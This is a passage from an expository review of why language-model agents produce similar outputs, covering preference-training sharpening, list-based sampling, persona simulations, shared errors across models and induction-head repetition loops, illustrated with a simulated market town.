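The same arithmetic affects how a population reacts to an event. Suppose each shop either waits for the cart or orders by boat, and raters consider the two equally useful. If the bridge notice raises the base model's probability of ordering by boat from 10% to 30%, about six of the twenty shops would use the boat. After cubing, the probability rises only from 0.1% to about 7%, so one or two would. If the notice instead raises the base model's probability from 40% to 60%, the probability after cubing rises from 23% to 77%. Sharpening can therefore hide a response when the boat remains the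 unlikely choice and exaggerate it when the boat becomes the more likely one. If raters instead prefer the plan that takes account of the bridge, as good raters presumably would, r_true also pushes towards the boat.

The evidence for a positive α comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

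This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Even among equally correct answers, a clearly written one may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the estimated bias may be a preference for real quality. The estimates also can't be used directly as values of γ, because they are based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

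Preference training could narrow the answers even if raters had no such taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The scores correlated less with the ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. A developer who trains on such scores may teach the model to favour one of several equally good answers. The lower correlation is not conclusive, though, because any scorer's correlation with human ratings falls when the ratings hardly vary.

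### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. The reasoning is that the most likely answer to a request for one joke is a stock joke, whereas the most likely list contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities is supposed to bring the list closer to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

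The paper's tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the table below, the first number is 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity). The number in brackets is people's average diversity rating for pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
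| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

The list with probabilities did best on every task, but much of the gain came from requesting a list at all. By the embedding measure, a plain list achieved 89% of the improvement for jokes and about 60% for stories. People also rated jokes from a plain list as more diverse, but rated stories from a plain list as hardly more diverse than stories requested one at a time. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, mostly in the smaller models, though a version in which the model reasoned first avoided this.

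The method also helped outside creative writing. In one test, models played people whom a persuader asked to donate to a charity, and the method brought the amounts they gave closer to those of real participants. In another, GPT-4.1 used the method to write 1,000 mathematics problems for training a smaller model. The smaller model scored 32.7% on three mathematics tests, compared with 30.5% when the problems came from plain lists and 26.1% when GPT-4.1 wrote them one at a time. It scored 27.2% without this training, so training on the problems written one at a time slightly lowered its score.

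A separate test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. GPT-4o wrote up to 50 answers to each of a set of simple questions. A plain request to list answers covered 89.8% of the possible answers, and also asking for probabilities lowered this to 84.3%. With another pair of prompts, one of which was the original wording from *Verbalized Sampling*, coverage was 68.1% without probabilities and 68.6% with them. The request for probabilities may therefore matter less than the rest of the wording.

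Each shop could use the method by asking its model for five plans and picking one at random. This would spread the shops over more plans even if all twenty received the same list. It would help with the closed bridge only if at least one plan on the list accounted for the closure.

Researchers disagree about whether prompts and sampling settings can make answers varied enough. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They consider changes to training a crucial part of the solution, because users should not have to configure variety themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a weak test, since a reanalysis of its inventors' human ratings shows no gain in diversity. They found that rewording a request substantially increased the spread of embeddings. But with the prompt that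 increased the spread most, which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be chance.

### Whether the sameness starts before preference training

If raters' tastes were the main cause, a model's answers should be fairly diverse until preference training begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families whose developers publish intermediate versions. They used the same 100 requests, sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The table shows the average similarity among 50 answers from one model to one request.

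| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning. This is convincing for OLMo, where preference training added only about 0.03 to the similarity score. It is much less convincing for Tülu, whose smaller model scored 0.706 after supervised fine-tuning, about the same as answers with different ideas. Most of its similarity above that level appeared during preference training, which raised the score by nearly 0.1.

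They next tested whether supervised fine-tuning creates the favourite answers or only reveals them. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested. The model still developed strong favourites on most of those topics, such as time as a river and nostalgia as a photograph. It had learned the format from the examples, but the favourites must have come from elsewhere, presumably pretraining.

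They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share reached only 1% to 12%. An implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, never appeared in the output when added once. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. Developers use far larger fine-tuning datasets, in which repeated examples are common, so fine-tuning could still introduce new habits.

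Base models also converged without further training when given the right prompt. When the prompt only began a metaphor about time, Llama's continuations ranged from rubber bands to worms. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its continuations compared time to a river. Under the same prompt, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of continuations, respectively. All three models, however, most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

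These results weaken the idea that base models are diverse and that preference training makes them less so. They do not rule out an influence from chatbots, because recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, and a cheerful opening may lead a base model to imitate that output. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. The examples in the prompt also mattered. With Llama, the river's share was 82% after three well-known metaphors and 27% after three less conventional ones.

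The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Raising probabilities to a power has no effect if all the answers are equally likely, so typicality bias matters only if the model already favours some answers. Pretraining can create these favourites, and preference training can then strengthen them. But the power γ never changes the order of the options, and some of Llama's favourites changed between the base model and the fine-tuned versions. Either the different prompts brought out different favourites, or the training did more than strengthen existing ones.

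Further training does not have to make a model's outputs less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either more or less diverse than their target, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both problems. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the full spread of people's answers to opinion questions instead of a single correct answer. On questions outside the training set, this reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13, while adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 0.17. But in a related experiment, a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

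The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes preference-training methods that deliberately keep rare, high-quality answers among the preferred examples. Developers could use them to try to reduce the sharpening during the training that causes it.

### Matching people or guessing right

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, the accuracy optimisation hypothesis. If a model is rewarded for matching the opinion of a person it knows nothing about, its best strategy is to give the most common opinion every time. Let p_i be the share of people who hold opinion i and q_i the probability that the model gives it. The chance of a match is Σ p_i q_i, which can't exceed the largest p_i and reaches it only when the model always gives the most common opinion. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that gives each opinion in proportion to its share matches 30% of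 the time, while one that always gives the most common opinion matches 40% of the time.

One study tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from a 2020 survey of American voters, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. The prompts described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, fewer than 5% of people departed from their group's most common answer in 40% of the real groups. GPT-4's answers were this uniform in 80% of groups. On immigration, the share of such groups was 30% for people and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The real gap is probably wider, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group on average, and a group with one respondent always counts as unanimous.

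On immigration, GPT-4's answers would match those of a randomly chosen member of the same group 55% of the time, after weighting for population. Always giving the group's most common answer would match 59% of the time, and answering in proportion to the group's real opinions would match 45% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore much closer to always giving the most common answer than to reproducing the group's spread of opinion. A skewed sample of opinion could explain why a model favours the wrong answer for some groups, but it does not so easily explain why the model's answers are nearly unanimous within so many groups.

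The proof does not apply to pretraining, however, because it assumes that each guess earns credit only for being right. As Jo points out, the penalty used in pretraining is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution. Optimisation for accuracy more plausibly describes later training that rewards single answers. All four models in the study had gone through further training, so the results can't separate its effects from those of pretraining.

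### Errors shared across companies

The evidence so far concerns questions without a right answer, where sameness may be harmless. It is more worrying when different models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. On a second set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised it by only about 2 points.

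These effects are small next to the overall excess over guessing, which was nearly 30 points on both sets. Almost every pair of models exceeded the guessing rate, including pairs from different companies. If the baker's model fails to detect that the bridge is closed, a bookseller who uses another company's model can't count on that model to detect the closure. Jiang and colleagues give a similar warning about combining models to gain variety.

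More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This may be partly due to the tests, since the few questions that good models miss are likely to have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Even so, shops that each pick the best available model may end up with models whose errors are more alike than if the shops had chosen carelessly.

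Two models from the same developer can work differently inside. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured how similarly 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models from the same family were usually more alike, but the lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In a guessing game where one model gave a one-word hint and the other had to find the target, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. When pairs wrote stories or brainstormed together, the more similar ones produced less novel work.

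## Similarity that comes from shared prompts and personas

Agents that share a model usually share most of their prompt as well. A shortened version of what the baker's agent might receive each morning looks like this:

> You are taking part in a simulation of a small town. You are **Marta**, a **cautious** **baker** of **52**. You run a shop on the market square. Stock arrives by cart every morning. You can restock, change prices, advertise, order goods by another route or close for the day. [About 300 words follow on the layout of the town, credit, opening hours and the latest notices.] Write your plan for today in no more than 60 words. Be realistic and helpful to your customers.

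The bookseller's prompt differs only in the four words in bold, which become "Tomas", "bold", "bookseller" and "27". These are roughly 1% of the prompt's 370 or so words.

A few words can change a model's whole reply, as adding "reply in French" would, but most of the text that bears on today's plan is the same in both prompts: the cart, the list of actions, the notices and the request to be helpful. A language model gives each possible continuation a score, and the odds between two continuations are e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose there are only two plans, and the shared text puts waiting for the cart 3 points ahead of ordering by boat. Marta's baker persona adds 0.5 to that lead, and Tomas's bookseller persona subtracts 1. The odds in favour of waiting are then e^3.5 ≈ 33 to 1 for Marta and e^2 ≈ 7.4 to 1 for Tomas, so Marta orders by boat 3% of the time and Tomas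 12%. Tomas is four times as likely to use the boat, yet both shops wait for the cart on about 85% of mornings.

### A thousand personas

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested how much variety comes from personas far more detailed than Marta's. They combined 26 attributes, including age, religion, occupation, hobbies and political leaning, and discarded contradictory combinations such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. Eight models played every persona in a 44-question personality test, a set of 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. For the personality test, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

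Each agent's answers to the personality test form a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. Three measures describe the cloud.

Coverage is the share of the human range that the agents reach. Each person's point is the centre of a sphere whose radius is the distance to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one agent.

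Uniformity is how evenly the agents spread out. The Hopkins statistic compares u, the distance from a random place in the space to the nearest agent, with w, the distance from an agent to its nearest fellow agent:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If the agents form tight clumps, a random place is usually far from all of them, while each agent has a close neighbour. If the average distance to the nearest agent is 3 from a random place and 1 from another agent, H is 0.75. H is about 0.5 when agents are scattered at random, and lower when they are evenly spaced, as on a grid.

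Complexity is the number of independent ways in which the agents differ. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, so the rate of growth reveals the dimension. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an agent to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(r_ℓ / r_k) ]⁻¹, with ℓ running from 1 to k−1.

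Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is needed because a population that lies along a single curve can pass close to most of the human points. In one illustration, such a population had a coverage of 0.89.

The table shows five of the eight models. The last two columns give the effective number of answer options used, out of five, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | LID | Options used, personality | Options used, moral dilemmas |
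|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 2.86 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |

No model resembled the human population on all three measures. Qwen3-4B reached most of the human range but varied in only half as many dimensions as people did. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had extra training on literary characters, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-playing model, would look like the best of the eight if coverage were ignored, because its agents varied a great deal, but they hardly ever varied in the ways that people do. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 closed little of the gap.

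The ranking also changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest range of answers on personality and the widest on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the narrowest range on the dilemmas, and in 17 of the 131 it gave the same answer for every persona. Diversity on one questionnaire therefore doesn't show that a population will be diverse in other ways.

Some of the clumping probably comes from the personas rather than the models. Each persona was low, neutral or high on each of five personality traits, which allows only 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A model that followed these levels perfectly and ignored everything else would produce clumps, whereas real people's traits vary continuously.

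Xiao and colleagues also argue that the most faithful models produce caricatures. In every model that followed the assigned levels closely, agents assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than 6 standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. They compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, which is too harsh because those groups were not sorted by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, people in the top third differ from people in the bottom third by about 4.1 standard deviations. Qwen3-32B is still extreme by this standard, but Qwen3-4B, at 4.2, is not.

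The eight models included no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so larger systems may do better. But within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model exaggerated traits more than the smallest one.

### The average persona

Wu and colleagues say that language-model agents tend to act as an "average persona", giving answers typical of a population and leaving out most of the variation around them. A simulation can therefore match a population's mean but not its variance. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people do.

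Wu and colleagues attribute the similarity to training that rewards common expressions over rare ones. Pretraining alone should not suppress rare answers, but later training can. Thin personas add to the problem because a description such as "a cautious baker of 52" contains nothing that would lead the model away from what most bakers would do.

Researchers often fail to check for this. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that 14 compared their agents with people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among people. Wu and colleagues would still trust broad patterns in a low-variance population whose average is right, but not exact proportions or the path of any single agent.

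The 11–20 money request game shows the problem in miniature. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on down. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the choices of the 108 students who first played it:

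| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The median is 17, and the effective number of choices, calculated from the entropy, is about 5.9. When Manning and Horton ran GPT-4o 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, it asked for 19 in 87% of runs. Its effective number of choices was therefore at most 2, regardless of how the other 13% were spread.

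Against these students, the best request would have been 17, which earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average. A request of 19 earns 19 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.2. Copies of a model that always ask for 19 earn only 19 when they play each other, because neither gets the bonus. A single player who asked for 18 among them would collect 38 every time.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had already run the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, all now old. Most of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, usually asked for 19 or 20. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose choices varied even more than people's. But in explaining its choices, it often described 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, so at least some of the variety came from misreading the rules.

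Giving the models personas did not make their choices more diverse. Gao and colleagues had 143 more people play the game, then gave the models those people's age, sex, race, income, education, religion and other details.

In one variant of the game, asking for 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. Among people, the share asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. This is weak evidence that the models failed to respond to the new rule, because models that already ask for 19 or 20 have little room to move in the direction that people did.

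### Adding more about the person

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a list of demographic labels describes a person poorly. They warn that an explicit label such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" can call up a stereotype, and recommend giving the model interviews, messages or social media posts that contain details about a particular person. Their main example is a set of 1,052 agents, each given the transcript of a long interview with a different real person. The agents predicted these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

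Much of such a score can come from knowing what people in general say rather than from capturing the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this on four datasets that together cover more than 400,000 people. They subtracted each question's average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. If the average is 60, a person who answers 75 deviates from it by 15 points, and a model that predicts 62 for that person deviates by 2. They then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations, which gives the share of individual variation that the model explains.

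In the first version of the study, the models explained 3.05%, against a ceiling of 53.6% set by how consistently people answered the same questions twice. This figure comes from the 1,728 people in the main dataset, not from all 400,000. In the revised version, which uses the best available prompt and a recalculated ceiling, the models explained 4.44% against a ceiling of 61.2%. Across the four datasets, the models explained between 1.8% and 10.8%.

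Comparing the models with the ceiling makes them look slightly worse than they are, because the ceiling is what a perfect predictor would reach. People's two sets of answers correlated at 0.612, so a person's earlier answer explains 0.612² ≈ 37% of the variation in the later one. The models explain far less than that too.

Richer personas improved the predictions. The model explained 0.10% of individual variation with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. These percentages are small but above chance, since the best result was 0.028% when the researchers shuffled the predictions among participants 10,000 times.

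The variation in one dataset may explain why more description helps so little. Only 6.4% of it came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, while 54.8% came from their lasting reactions to particular questions, and the rest was noise. A persona can convey that the baker is cautious, but not what this baker thinks about boats, unless it mentions something related. The models did much better on ten questions about policy than on the others, which fits this explanation.

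These results also cast doubt on the interview agents' 85%. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the scoring of another well-known study that similarly compares a model's accuracy with people's consistency. The model reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy, less than the 92.6% reached by giving everyone the average answer. They did not rescore the interview agents, which may have learned something more individual, but we can't tell from a high score of this kind whether they did.

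The agents in an invented town need to differ from each other about as much as people do, even if they don't match real people. The models fell short of this standard too. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of their answers to a typical question was 50% to 65% of the human figure.

### Separate histories

Agents can also come to differ through their experiences. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each had its own long-term memory and budget, and each time it woke, it received files describing who it was, which it could rewrite. One agent wrote essays and sold a book for $5, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

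Masumori and colleagues tested whether the agents were drifting apart by embedding their output and measuring its separability with the silhouette score. For each text, let a be the average distance to the same agent's other texts and b the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all texts. A text scores 0.2 if a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, and zero if it is as close to the other agent's texts as to its own agent's.

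Separability was near zero in early April for texts the agents wrote unprompted. It peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In the agents' shared chat channel, it remained near zero throughout.

The six agents ran on four different model families, but this alone did not make them separable, since they were hardly separable in early April. A more serious problem is that the researchers kept changing the system. In late April they removed instructions that cast the agents as personal assistants and told them they were artificial life. The rise in separability could come from the agents' histories, the new instructions, or both. Separate scores for the two agents that shared a Claude model and the two that shared a Gemini model would have helped, but the published score pools all six.

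The chat result fits the account of shared prompts. Agents with weeks of separate memories still sounded alike when they were all reading and answering the same messages, although messages on one topic will have similar embeddings whoever writes them. Because the score depends mostly on what agents write about, a composer and an essayist can score as different and might still respond in the same way when a bridge they use closes.

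### Changes of style and changes of decision

Persona details often show up in what an agent writes without affecting what it chooses. In Xiao and colleagues' self-introductions, 89% stated the persona's gender and 86% its country, though only 23% mentioned social class. On the moral dilemmas, the persona's political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. This may be partly because the shared instructions told every agent to judge as an impartial observer, which is close to telling it to ignore the persona. Personas can also affect substance more than style, as the richer personas did among Sarangi and colleagues' simulated social media users.

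Naming a trait in a prompt doesn't have a reliable effect on behaviour. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-5.2, playing a greedy proposer against a greedy partner, kept only 47% to 48% for itself, though this might be sensible because a greedy partner may refuse a small share. As a selfless proposer facing a fair partner, Claude Opus 4.8 kept nothing in one condition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 36% in another. Each condition had only ten runs, but the same label evidently had different effects.

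Agents match human choices more closely when their prompts specify how to decide. In the money request game, Manning and Horton wrote prompts that specified how many steps ahead an agent should reason, such as one to three. They then chose a mixture of these prompts to fit the students' choices. The KL divergence between the agents' and students' distributions of choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3. The same mixture reduced prediction error in four new games by 53% to 73%. Personas based on personality types or historical figures sometimes matched people in one version of the game but failed in others. The variety in the successful population came from the researchers, who used human data to decide how many agents should get each prompt.

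Details that should be irrelevant can decide which action a model chooses. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. When the two actions were equally attractive to the first player, every model, reasoning before it answered, picked whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 96% of replies. Foster used both orders equally often, so the totals were close to half and half, as if the models had been choosing at random. When Foster made one prize four times as large, the models chose the action that could win it at least 95% of the time, whatever the order, and people did almost exactly the same.

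If nothing in the prompt favours one plan, twenty shopkeepers who read the same menu in the same order may all take the first item. Shuffling the menu for each of them would vary their choices, but the variation would come from the menu order rather than from the shopkeepers. Stating the odds in the prompt doesn't work well either. Foster told the models to choose an option with a stated probability, and none did so reliably until they had a tool that supplied random numbers. A researcher who wants about six of the twenty shopkeepers to try the boat should have the harness make the random draw.

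## How past output in the context narrows later output

Training and shared prompts can make the twenty shops' plans alike on the first morning. From the second morning, each agent's context also contains its own earlier plans, either recent or retrieved from memory. The model predicts what is likely to follow those plans, which is usually another similar plan. Today's plan then joins yesterday's in the context, so tomorrow's plan follows two similar plans instead of one.

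### Copying from earlier text

An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Some, called induction heads, continue patterns that have already appeared in the context. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The induction head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word that followed the first, and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

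Suppose the baker's plan for day 9 was "Await delivery then restock", and on day 10 the model has just written "Await". An induction head matches this to the "Await" of day 9 and raises the probability of "delivery". If the program draws "delivery", the same process makes "then" more likely, and after that "restock", so one repeated word can bring back the whole phrase.

Copying narrows what an agent does only when the model chooses the more common plan more often than that plan appears in its context. Suppose a shop either waits for the cart or orders by boat, and only its past plans affect the choice. Let d be the share of cart plans in its context minus the share of boat plans, and let the odds of waiting be e^(c × d), where c is the strength of copying. If six of ten past plans waited for the cart, d is 0.2. With c = 1, the shop waits 55% of the time, which is less than the 60% in its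 context, so its plans drift back towards an even mix. With c = 3, it waits 65% of the time, and this climbs to about 93% as cart plans accumulate.

The same loop can delay a response to an event. With c = 3 and nine cart plans out of ten, the shop waits for the cart 92% of the time. If the bridge notice lowers the score for waiting by 2 points, this falls to 60%. With the same notice but no past plans, the shop would wait 12% of the time. Each boat plan that replaces a cart plan in the context lowers the score by another 0.6 points, so the loop soon begins to favour the boat.

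### Earlier work on repetition

Researchers first noticed this kind of loop in models that kept repeating the same words, especially when the program always chose the most likely text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations, and researchers have not yet decided between them. One is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text were more repetitive themselves. The other is that repetition is a property of the trained network, including its induction heads. The two explanations overlap, since Aoyama and Wilcox found in 2026 that whether induction heads form depends on the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text.

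Other work looked for the parts of the network involved in repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared induction heads with neurons that become active during repetition, in three small models. In one, Gemma-2B, the two were most common in the same layers. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and neurons near the output make the model continue it. The survey also describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output and suppress other heads. *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that once a loop has begun, it tends to reinforce itself and becomes hard to escape.

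These studies concern strings of repeated tokens. Agents seldom become that repetitive, but an agent can stay on one subject for weeks without repeating a sentence.

### Greater certainty after its own text

Reading its own text may also narrow a model's choices, even when the model doesn't copy any particular phrase. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had each of five chat models read its own answers and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between own and other answers was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion.

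They explain this partly by the low surprise of a model's own text, which consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The model internally represents how surprising the latest token was, and changing this representation changed the entropy of the output, so the link is causal. Even a base model's entropy fell as it went on writing at a low temperature, because it kept adding unsurprising tokens to its own context. Its entropy stayed about flat at a temperature of 1 and rose at a high temperature.

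However, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text came from later training. The base model of OLMo 3 had essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, a gap appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn, the part of a chat that the model normally writes. Preference training extended the gap to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning widened it. If this carries over to agents, the baker's model should be less certain of its next plan when the harness presents its old plans as a record in the prompt than when they appear in the conversation as its own earlier replies.

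In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. It usually fell as the text got longer, in base models as well as chat models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

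This seems to conflict with the flat entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in a base model at a temperature of 1. The sampling settings may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also used top-p at 0.9, so the text their models read contained fewer unlikely tokens than sampling from the full distribution would produce. The random-token experiment is also a crude way to test how a model's own text affects it, since gibberish would make the next token hard for any reader to predict.

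A low branching factor doesn't by itself mean that messages resemble one another. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that is about equally likely to produce either of two near-synonyms, each followed by almost the same text. Its branching factor at that step is 2, yet its outputs are nearly identical. Researchers have to compare an agent's messages directly to find out whether they become more alike over many rounds.

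### A thousand rounds of conversation

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for up to 1,000 rounds. They placed three copies of one model in a shared environment with no task, roles or reward. In each round the agents took turns in random order, writing at most 200 tokens at a temperature of 0.9. A separate model decided whether each message addressed the other agents, and if it did, they replied. Each agent's context contained its profile, the most recent rounds and older material retrieved from its own memory. The main experiment had three runs for each of five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4.

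Kong and colleagues embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the first block. Late in the runs, this distance averaged only 0.192. It barely grew over the second half of the runs, rising by about 0.001 per 100 rounds. Separate runs of the same model also remained similar to each other, although no text passed between them.

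They call this semantic collapse, meaning that the range of meanings narrows while the wording keeps varying. Their evidence that the wording keeps varying is weak, because they counted all the different words used since the start of the run. That count can never fall, and it could keep growing even if each new block of text used fewer different words than the last.

When a single agent ran alone for 200 rounds, its distance from its starting point also levelled off. Across four models, the average distance differed from that of groups of three by between −0.07 and +0.05, and none of these differences was statistically significant. An agent's own history is therefore enough to produce the plateau, even if other agents can add to it.

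To look for a mechanism, Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They identified its induction heads by giving it random sequences of tokens twice in a row, then searched the transcripts for tokens that were usually followed by one particular token but sometimes by others. The four strongest induction heads gave 21.4% of their attention to places where the usual successor had appeared, and 12.9% to matched places with a different successor. Over 759 such cases, the usual successor scored 3.92 points higher on average, or odds of about 50 to 1. It was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of cases.

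The model favoured the usual successor more in rounds where the heads retrieved it more strongly (a correlation of 0.62), and the retrieval grew somewhat stronger over the run. This fits the induction-head explanation but doesn't establish it, because Kong and colleagues didn't switch the heads off to see whether the output became more varied. A phrase may also be common in a transcript because any model would assign it a high probability, in which case the heads account for only part of the 50 to 1 ratio. Induction heads also explain repeated wording better than they explain a conversation that stays on the same subject in different words.

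Models settle into different habits. A classifier trained on short runs was 97.4% accurate at identifying which of the five models had produced a round of a long run, and it was no less accurate near the end of those runs. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that, across 18 runs, agents without a task fell into patterns typical of their model. Models can also differ in how much their output narrows. In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), agents had to give words whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash converged on a narrow set of words, while GPT-5 nano explored more widely.

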